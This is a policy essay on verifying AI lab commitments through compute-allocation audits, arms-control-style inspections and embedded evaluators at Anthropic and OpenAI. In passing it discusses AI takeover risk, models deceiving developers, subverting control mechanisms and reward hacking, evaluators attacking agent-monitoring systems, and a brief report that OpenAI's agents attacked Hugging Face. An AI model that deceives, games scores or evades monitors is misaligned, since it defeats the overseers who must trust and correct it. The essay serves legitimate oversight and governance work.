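The Forum also cautions against deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause of an incident. Companies could instead send a short notice of the known facts within days and a fuller analysis later.

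### What to tell the public, auditors and rivals

Under START I, the rival government learned more than the public did. The US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* shows that each side promised not to publish the other's notifications, apart from listed exceptions. AI companies currently tell their rivals little about their compute or internal models beyond what they tell the public, with good reason, because details of a training run could help a competitor copy it. An auditor bound by confidentiality can see more than rivals or the public. The table shows one way to divide the information.

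| Provision | The public | An auditor | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of training runs | Yearly number of notices | Code, data and chip records for each run | Identifier, size range and dates |
| Cap on capabilities research | Share of compute in each category | Records of every job | The public figures, plus any suspected breach |
| Tests before internal deployment | Summary in a risk report | Full results and staff access records | Register of models with dates |
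| Incident reporting | An account once it is safe to publish | Internal logs and the investigation | Prompt notice with the known facts |
| Misuse safeguards | Description of the safeguards | Confidential test results | Jailbreaks that defeated them |

### VCAD, an audited account of compute

The cap on capabilities research needs the most detailed declaration, because it concerns how a company divides its compute among thousands of jobs. Verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) is the most developed proposal for such a declaration. A company regularly reports how it uses its compute, and an independent auditor checks the report. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policy for it, set out VCAD in November 2026. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes four steps.

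1. **Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, with the chip type, the time and the number of chip-hours. For a research job, it also records the owner, the code and the datasets, and it links the job to any AI agent that launched it. For a job that runs a finished model, it records the account, the model and the amount of text processed. It keeps the transcript too, unless the customer has a contract that forbids this.
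2. **Classification.** Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on an Nvidia H100, and estimates how much compute was idle.
3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. It explains its methods, estimates its error rate and lists any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes around 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random so that larger projects are more likely to appear.
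4. **Verification.** A third-party auditor checks the disclosure.

The random sample could be quite effective at detecting large-scale mislabelling. If a company had mislabelled projects accounting for 10% of its non-capabilities compute, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If the figure were 2%, the chance would fall to about 45%. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project belonged in the other category. The sample also cannot reveal jobs missing from the log.

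Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires, then moving as soon as possible to financial disclosures or direct regulation. Anthropic may be a good candidate for financial disclosures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that it launched its initial public offering on 19 November. Investors in a listed company can sue over misleading statements, and Dean and Larsen expect liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully themselves.

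### The example shares and the one-year delay

In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) use hypothetical figures to illustrate how a company might reallocate its compute.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
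| Non-capabilities R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities allocation, which falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the company could recover some of the cost by selling more services.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems improve their successors at an accelerating rate) by one year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to build a more durable system. They published the proposal quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

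A simple calculation suggests that a delay of this size is plausible. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15%, with labour and total compute unchanged, would multiply the rate of progress by (15/66)^0.45, or about 0.51, so a year's work would take about two years.

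In practice, neither labour nor compute would stay the same. AI agents do much of the research labour, and their compute for capabilities research would also count towards the cap, so progress could slow further. But a cap on the *share* of compute does not stop the total from growing. Once a company had 4.4 times as many chips, 15% of them would equal the 66% it used before. Labs that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to lower the percentage over time or limit the absolute amount.

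### What an error of 6% would mean

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company might misclassify capabilities work or leave out computing done elsewhere on its behalf. Executives might lie, or staff might hide work from them. Misclassification and omission can happen without explicit deception if teams come under pressure to meet a target, so Dean and Larsen recommend that companies explicitly deny both in their reports.

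They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even when a company is trying hard to evade the rules. They don't specify the base for this percentage in their summary of the claim, but they probably mean 6% of the company's total compute, since the disclosures use that base. A company that reported 15% for capabilities might then actually be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. If they meant 6% of the reported capabilities figure, the true share would be at most about 16%, a minor overrun.

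The larger error would also matter for the notice provision. In a company with 400,000 chips like those at Abilene, 6% is 24,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about eight months under the previous section's assumptions. Whichever reading is right, the figure comes from an argument about a system that no company has yet tested. Later evidence might come from hardware that can prove what a chip computed.

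### Research that serves both safety and capabilities

Some research makes models both safer and more capable. For example, a technique that helps a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents and also make the model better at writing code. A company near its cap would want to call such work safety research.

Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities work. Their definition covers any compute that improves capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. They admit many edge cases, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't use the other category for large capability gains. This strict rule makes evasion harder, but it also means that safety research with some effect on capabilities would have to compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same 15%. A company in a race might cut the safety research first.

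An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), tries to avoid the classification problem. It suggests that companies devote, for example, at least 70% of compute to customers and 25% to "transparent" safety research. Auditors would check that the company published all the code and results, with limited exceptions, rather than judge whether the research was really about safety. A company has less reason to use that compute for capabilities research if its competitors can read the results.

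Publication would also help companies outside the agreement, and some safety results, such as new ways to defeat safeguards, are dangerous to publish. Labs could instead share results only with one another. The commenter on the Frontier Model Forum thought such private channels might make companies more willing to share sensitive safety research. Sharing would remove most of the advantage a result gives a lab over other signatories, but not over everyone else.

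Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant that handles enough of a listed chemical has to declare it, even if the chemical will be used to make ink. Labs could similarly list activities that always count towards the cap, such as generating training data or testing new training algorithms. Auditors would then argue less about researchers' intentions, but new kinds of research that were not on the list would keep appearing.

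### Whether other rules depend on these accounts

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs such disclosures, even a plan that never mentions compute. He reasons that a company can evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. An auditor therefore has to establish that the visible chips are doing what the company claims and that there are no hidden ones.

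Suppose labs agree to wait several months before using a new model for their own research. An auditor would have to confirm that no internal job is running the model, which requires a record of all internal jobs. The auditor would also need to check that the lab is not doing the research through the version it sells to customers. The same reasoning applies to rules that require approval before a training run.

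Lifland says he has medium confidence in these arguments. They are persuasive for three of the five sample provisions: the notice of training runs, the cap and the tests before internal deployment. They matter much less for misuse safeguards, which a rival can test on the released model. Incident reporting falls in between, since logs could help an auditor find an unreported incident but would not show which events were serious. The necessary measurements also seem feasible. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified today or in the near future.

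Critics have mostly objected to the cap, not the accounts. Anton Leicht writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that limits on inputs such as compute are easy to measure and agree to but "seem fairly easy to game". He would combine them with safety standards that companies must meet before continuing, and with limits on how much progress they can make at a time. Dean and Larsen's own doubts about their basic method support his concern.

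The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger would rather block internal deployment than reallocate compute. Lifland and Dean, writing as elifland and romeo (2026), replied in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They thought a cap on R&D compute was about as good as a delay on internal use, or slightly better, and that the best policy would combine the two if politics allowed. The cap would slow research immediately, while the delay would matter more in the long term. If Lifland is right about what a delay requires, Hubinger's approach would also need an account of compute.

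The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes shifting resources away from automated AI research only after that research crosses agreed risk thresholds. Labs that chose this approach would still benefit from starting the accounts early, because otherwise they would have to build the accounting system after the danger had appeared.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute for safety work from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Taking compute from customers and doing most of the safety work early reduces this to 51%. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. Larsen and Dean's example instead gives customers much more compute.

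Gan's result assumes a regulator who limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it does not test the long slowdown that supporters of a cap want. It suggests, however, that labs unwilling to accept a long delay could agree on a minimum share for safety research instead of a maximum for capabilities. According to Gan, committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also advances capabilities. An auditor would therefore have to examine projects that serve both purposes under a minimum, just as under a cap.

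## On-site inspection: what treaty inspectors may do

A company that publishes a compute account under VCAD produces most of the evidence itself, as governments did when they declared their weapons. Inspectors made those declarations harder to fake because they could choose a site, reach it within hours and count what was there.

The Soviet Union first accepted intrusive inspection in principle in October 1986, at the Reykjavik summit. Fourteen months later it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the precedent that Anthropic cited. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them by May 1991. Its inspection rules were the strictest in nuclear arms control at the time. The State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* includes these rules with the treaty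 text.

### Six types of inspection

| Type | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Was the first declaration true? | INF inspectors checked declared bases and support sites between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect. |
| Routine | Do the accounts still match what is on site? | International inspectors regularly measure nuclear material at declared civilian plants. |
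| Short-notice | Is the declaration true today, at a site the host did not choose? | Each side could make 20 such INF inspections a year at first, with 16 hours' notice. |
| Elimination | Did the party destroy what it promised to destroy? | INF inspectors watched the destruction of missiles and launchers, with 72 hours' notice. |
| Continuous monitoring | Is a factory still turning out a banned item? | Up to 30 INF inspectors watched a factory's exits all year. |
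| Challenge | Is a particular suspicion correct? | A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. |

The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 over 13 years. Most of the quota was for the years after the last missile was gone, when inspectors were checking that neither side had brought the missiles back. For that reason, they could also return to bases that had closed.

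Routine inspections usually come with more warning. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government gets 48 hours' notice of a visit to a plant that handles the second most tightly controlled group of chemicals, and 120 hours' notice for less sensitive plants. The government then uses its own law to give the inspectors access to a private firm's premises.

### An INF inspection, hour by hour

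A short-notice inspection followed a fixed timetable:

1. At least 16 hours before landing, the inspecting side sent the arrival time and the inspectors' names. It did not yet name the site.
2. Between 4 and 24 hours after the arrival time, the team leader named the site.
3. Within an hour, the host had to stop missiles, launchers and related equipment from leaving it.
4. The host had to deliver the team to the site within nine hours of learning which one it was.
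5. After a briefing of up to an hour, as many as ten inspectors had 24 hours to look around. The host's escorts could agree to eight more.
6. Within two hours of finishing, the team leader handed over a written report in English and Russian.

The host therefore knew for at least 20 hours that an inspection was coming, but had only an hour to move anything after learning the location. That hour was of limited use, because a missile launcher is a large vehicle and satellites might see it on the road.

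An AI company could do much more with an hour, such as withdrawing staff access to a model, deleting a copy or moving one to another data centre. A similar rule would need to make companies preserve logs and model files automatically from the moment the inspectors named their target, or preferably all the time.

### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

Inspectors could not tell from occasional visits whether the Soviet Union had stopped making the SS-20, the most important missile that the treaty banned. The factory at Votkinsk was still legally assembling the long-range SS-25, which had a stage that looked like one of the SS-20's from outside. A banned missile could have left the factory between visits.

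American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory and watched its exits. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing missiles. The treaty allowed this for up to 13 years.

Any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to leave through a single gate, served by one road and one railway line. Inspectors could weigh and measure the vehicle. If the host declared that a large vehicle held no missile, they could look inside. If the vehicle did hold a missile, they could take an image of the closed container and, eight times a year, have a container opened to measure the missile's stages.

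Monitoring the Votkinsk gate gave the inspectors good evidence about production without access to the factory floor. An AI company's closest equivalent to the gate is probably the internal service through which staff and AI agents send requests to a model. Monitoring software there could record when a new model comes into use without copying every request. The comparison holds only if all requests go through that service, but engineers can often run a model directly on a group of chips.

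### Choosing the site and the inspectors

For a short-notice INF inspection, the inspecting government could choose any site among the bases and support facilities that the other side had declared. It also chose the inspectors, who had to be its own citizens. Under the inspection protocol published by the Federation of American Scientists, each side could list up to 200 people for visits and another 200 for monitoring the factory gate. The host had 20 days to review the names and could reject individuals. It could later remove anyone who broke the rules.

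The White House Accord gives the inspected company much more control than the INF rule does, since each company hires its own auditor. A clause closer to the INF rule would let the other companies nominate auditors and let the inspected company reject those with a conflict of interest.

Direct inspection between rivals also becomes harder to manage as more parties join. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties supplied the inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time. If each of the accord's six signatories inspected the other five, they would need 30 separate arrangements. A shared inspectorate would need six, and a company would find it harder to dismiss the inspectorate's findings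 as a competitor's attack.

### Measurements and reports

Inspectors under the INF Treaty could bring tape measures, scales and radiation detectors. They could enter any building or open any container large enough to hold a banned missile, a missile stage or a launcher. They could measure smaller buildings and containers only from outside, and they could not take a missile apart. The size rule protected unrelated secrets, which is also the purpose of managed access in later treaties.

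The inspectors could not operate their own cameras. If they wanted a photograph, the host's escort took it with the inspectors' instant camera and gave each side a print. When something looked ambiguous, they could ask for an explanation through the escort. If the explanation did not satisfy them, they put the question and the photographs in their report.

The host could add comments to the report but had no right to delete the inspectors' findings. One person from each side signed it, and each government kept a copy. Inspectors needed their own government's permission to disclose what they had learned. The rival government therefore got the information it needed, but the report did not automatically become public.

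### New START's quota and Russia's refusal

New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides them into ten Type One inspections, at sites with deployed weapons, and eight Type Two inspections, at sites with only non-deployed ones. On a Type One visit to a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried.

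START I had allowed 28 inspections a year, and some critics thought New START's 18 were too few. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that New START covered only 35 sites in Russia, against 70 across four former Soviet countries under START I. It quoted Admiral Mullen's estimate that there were almost twice as many inspections per site as before. That estimate holds only if the 18 inspections count as 28 of the old kind, on the grounds that one Type One inspection collected information that used to take two. If each inspection is counted once, the rate rose from 0.40 to 0.51 per site, an increase of a little more than a quarter.

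The two governments had carried out 252 inspections by February 2018, according to the Arms Control Association. They appear to have used their whole quota, since 18 inspections a year for each government adds up to 252 over seven years.

Both governments agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 (Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*). In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that its own lacked equal access. The State Department declared in January 2023 that this refusal violated the treaty (Air & Space Forces Magazine). Russia suspended its participation the following month.

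Washington could not force its inspectors into a site. If they were refused entry, it could complain, withhold its own data and treat the refusal itself as a breach. Similarly, under the INF Treaty, a government could take a dispute to a joint commission or, in an extreme case, withdraw with six months' notice.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending the legal right to inspect and leaving each side to rely on satellites, other intelligence and the other's assurances. Russia promised to observe the main limits for as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The two governments also discussed an informal arrangement, but it was unclear from the reports whether it would include verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). In late September, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should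 have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

The war in Ukraine contributed to the breakdown, although it was unrelated to the number of warheads on a missile. AI companies that sue each other or compete for the same customers could have similar quarrels. They would be wise to state in their agreement that an unrelated dispute does not suspend inspections and that refusing an inspector is a breach.

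### Looking for undeclared sites

Inspectors under the INF and New START treaties mostly checked whether governments' declarations were accurate. They chose sites from lists the governments supplied, and a government with a secret missile base would not have listed it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In response to its failure in Iraq, it introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a country can add to its ordinary safeguards. The protocol widens what the country must declare and gives inspectors access to more places. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, but if they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice.

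Before the Additional Protocol, the agency could ask to visit suspect sites, but each request was a serious political step. Baker finds that the protocol made such visits much more frequent by making them less politically difficult to request. Inspectors also rely on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system, which is encouraging, although a successfully hidden programme would not appear in the record.

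According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year in more than 1,300 facilities, or just over two per facility. Cameras and seals cover much of the time between visits. The study found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties.

### Why no country has demanded a challenge inspection

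The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the strongest inspection right on paper. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, can wait until 12 hours before its team lands to name the site. The organisation's Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accuser, the accused and the council receive the inspectors' report.

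There is no public record of any member requesting a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this to politics, since governments tend not to demand an inspection when a great power backs the suspected violator.

Other features of the procedure probably discourage governments from using it. The accuser has to make a formal charge and may have to reveal intelligence to support it. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks reckless and the accused looks innocent. Inspectors could easily find nothing even when the accusation is correct, because the host can take up to 108 hours, or four and a half days, to let them in after they land. They can watch the exits in the meantime, but the host still has plenty of time to clean a laboratory.

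Governments also have less confrontational options. In October 2021, 45 countries used the convention's clarification procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of opposition politician Alexei Navalny. This avoided a dispute over access but left Russia free to give unhelpful answers.

The right may still have deterred some violations, which the record would not show. But a threat that nobody has carried out in almost three decades is likely to become less effective.

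Rival labs would have their own reasons to stay silent about suspected violations. Anthropic, for example, rents Colossus 1 from xAI's parent company, so if it suspected xAI of breaking an agreement, it would have to consider how an accusation might affect its lease.

In June 2026, Uppsala University published a proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues for a treaty between states, with a monitoring network that would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. An unusual pattern in computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would need to accuse another. The proposal leaves open how sensitive the triggers should be.

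Suppose a system checks six companies every month, and each flag leads to an inspection. The system catches 80% of breaches and flags 5% of the months in which a company has done nothing wrong. If there is one breach a year, it will produce about 3.6 false alarms and 0.8 correct ones a year, so fewer than one in five inspections will find a breach. An inspection would then carry little stigma, which is useful, but innocent companies would bear most of the disruption.

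Electricity data would also be of little use for checking some promises. Staff who start using an untested model may run it on the same chips that served customers the day before. A better trigger for that provision would be a request to any model that has no test date in the company's register. Because the company keeps those records, someone would first have to confirm that they are complete.

### Inspecting the tests before internal deployment

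If a lab promised its rivals that it would not deploy any new model internally until the model passed agreed tests, an inspector would have to compare four kinds of evidence.

A lab saves many versions of a model during training, and a little extra training can change how the model behaves. The inspector would therefore need to confirm that the version staff use is the one that passed. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, can show whether two files match.

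Besides the final score, the test records should include the model's answers, the settings and the dates. Without these, the inspector could not tell whether the lab ran the whole test or repeated it until the model passed.

Access logs show who used the model and when. Use before the model passes its tests does not prove a breach, because testers have to use the model to test it. The inspector would look for signs of ordinary work, such as a tester's account being used to add code to a product or launch a training experiment.

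Staff interviews can fill gaps in the logs. An engineer might remember using the model under a code name, or on chips the company left out of its register. INF inspectors had to ask questions through an escort, so labs would need to add a right for inspectors to speak to staff in private.

A single visit would miss much even with all this access. If a lab breaches a commitment by using a model for six weeks before testing it, an inspector who arrives on a random day of the year has about a 12% chance of finding the breach in progress. Four random visits raise the chance to 39%, and 20, the INF Treaty's initial quota, raise it to 91%. Complete logs would help more than extra visits because they would let an inspector discover the breach months later. An embedded evaluator could also notice new models as they appear.

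The table applies each type of inspection to this provision.

| Type | Company equivalent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Soon after signing, inspectors compare the first register of internal models with the company's files and access logs. | Models on computers that the company did not list |
| Routine | Every quarter, inspectors check that each new model passed its tests before ordinary work began. | Ordinary work that staff recorded as testing |
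| Short-notice | Inspectors name a model or team, and the company preserves all related records at once. | Use that never entered the logs |
| Elimination | Inspectors confirm that staff can no longer use a model that failed. | A copy stored elsewhere |
| Continuous monitoring | An evaluator or monitoring software watches the internal service that gives staff access to models. | Requests sent directly to a model by another route |
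| Challenge | After a tip that engineers are using an untested model, inspectors can examine any team, office or data centre. | Evidence that the company destroyed before they got in |

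## Embedded evaluators as a company form of inspection

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing AI companies have to the inspectors who lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk. Anthropic and OpenAI opened internal systems to outside assessors in the second half of 2026. Each company chose its own evaluators and agreed terms with them separately, and neither arrangement gives a rival any role.

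### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Its staff began an assessment inside Anthropic on 12 August 2026, a month before Amodei published his pledge, and finished on 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The assessment took about 28 person-weeks in total, less than a full team of 30 inspectors at Votkinsk worked in a single week.

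Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

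Amodei promised that the access would be ongoing. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could withdraw the access at any time.

Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and "no settled system" for funding them.

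### Four pilots at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI said it wanted outside assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Assessors would check the evidence and whether staff had followed the conditions in the safety case. OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before publication and the right to request redactions.

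On 16 November it named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for attempts by models to subvert alignment or control mechanisms, during training, testing and internal deployment (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
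- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task.
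- **Goodfire**, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

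Transluce controls the wording of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI's board committee will receive the full version. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious problem for the provision on tests before internal deployment. If Transluce found engineers using an untested internal model, it could tell the committee but not OpenAI's rivals.

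Apollo, by contrast, cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that colleagues had used a model for ordinary work before it passed its tests, and OpenAI declined to attest to this, Apollo would need a log or some other proof to publish it. Without proof, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, and explain how this limited its conclusions.

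OpenAI's protocols also include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually require people to wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses.

### How the terms compare with inspectors' rights

The table sets these terms beside the rights of treaty inspectors, mostly from the INF Treaty.

| Term | Treaty inspectors | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
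|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Up to 10 on a short-notice visit, or 30 at a factory gate | Six people | Six people from Apollo |
| Duration | 24 hours for a short-notice visit, up to 13 years at a factory | Eleven weeks for the first assessment, with a promise of ongoing access | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Selection | The inspecting government chooses, and the host can reject individuals | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the four organisations and must approve Transluce's staff |
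| Systems covered | Any space at a declared site large enough to hold a banned item | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, tests and training records |
| Choice of questions | The treaty defines what inspectors check | METR assesses risks and reviews Anthropic's risk reports | Each pilot has an agreed subject, and METR sets priorities within one training run |
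| Staff interviews | Inspectors ask questions through an escort | METR held about fifteen in its first assessment | Apollo can speak to pre-approved staff, with limits on what it may publish |
| Report | The rival government receives it, and the host can comment but not delete | METR publishes it, and Anthropic can require some redactions | Assessors publish, and OpenAI can request redactions |
| Conflicts of interest | Inspectors are citizens of the inspecting state | Evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic | Disclosures and cooling-off periods |
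| Refused access | The other government can treat it as a breach | METR can disclose that Anthropic required redactions | Apollo and Transluce can describe the limits on their work |
| Ending the arrangement | Either government can withdraw with six months' notice | Anthropic can end it at will, according to Gyges | The pilots end on schedule, and more access would need OpenAI's agreement |

Evaluators have some advantages over inspectors. They can stay for weeks and study records of events that happened before they arrived. They can also publish their findings, whereas INF inspectors needed their government's permission to disclose what they had learned. But inspectors had rights that their own government had negotiated with the host, while OpenAI breaks no promise to Anthropic or Google if it refuses a request from Transluce.

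### What the evaluators have found

Apollo's pilot is a few weeks old, and Transluce's was due to begin in early December, so most of the evidence comes from METR's work with Anthropic. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and two shorter exercises on the systems that companies use to monitor their AI agents. In the first exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring. In the second, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

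The reviews have been more critical than a company would probably be of itself. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, but did not think Anthropic's report supported that conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR based its own conclusion partly on later evidence, including its own tests.

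On 20 October METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, the danger that a model will act against its developers' intentions. It published two more documents on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3.

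Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, it put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

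Anthropic's public wording was not necessarily false, since its central estimate was below two, but a rival relying on it would have been less worried than the private report justified. INF inspectors made a similar check when they compared a Soviet declaration with what was on the base. The Anthropic case is the best evidence so far that embedded evaluators can correct a company's account of itself.

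### Limited access and close ties

Critics of OpenAI's pilots mostly object to their narrow scope. Altman had promised independent evaluators employee-like access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge. Some former OpenAI safety researchers called the conditions unacceptable.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule might deter employees from reporting a breach.

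OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, argued that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A company that controls both the interviews and the statements can slow an investigation of its own conduct, though limits may be reasonable in a first pilot and an official statement can prevent an assessor from publishing a rumour.

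Gyges's objections to METR are more about its social and financial ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic. METR also accepts free use of AI models, which is worth money. Gyges traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but has no proof that anyone intended that money for METR.

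METR says it runs on donations, takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier companies. It publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. It received about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it probably doesn't depend on any one lab's free services.

The published reviews count somewhat against Gyges's view. METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that a headline figure was less informative than it should have been. Yet in May and November it also accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would do that if the risk was low, but so would a friendly one. Reviews by a second organisation with no social ties to the company would help to distinguish the two.

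### Access without usable evidence

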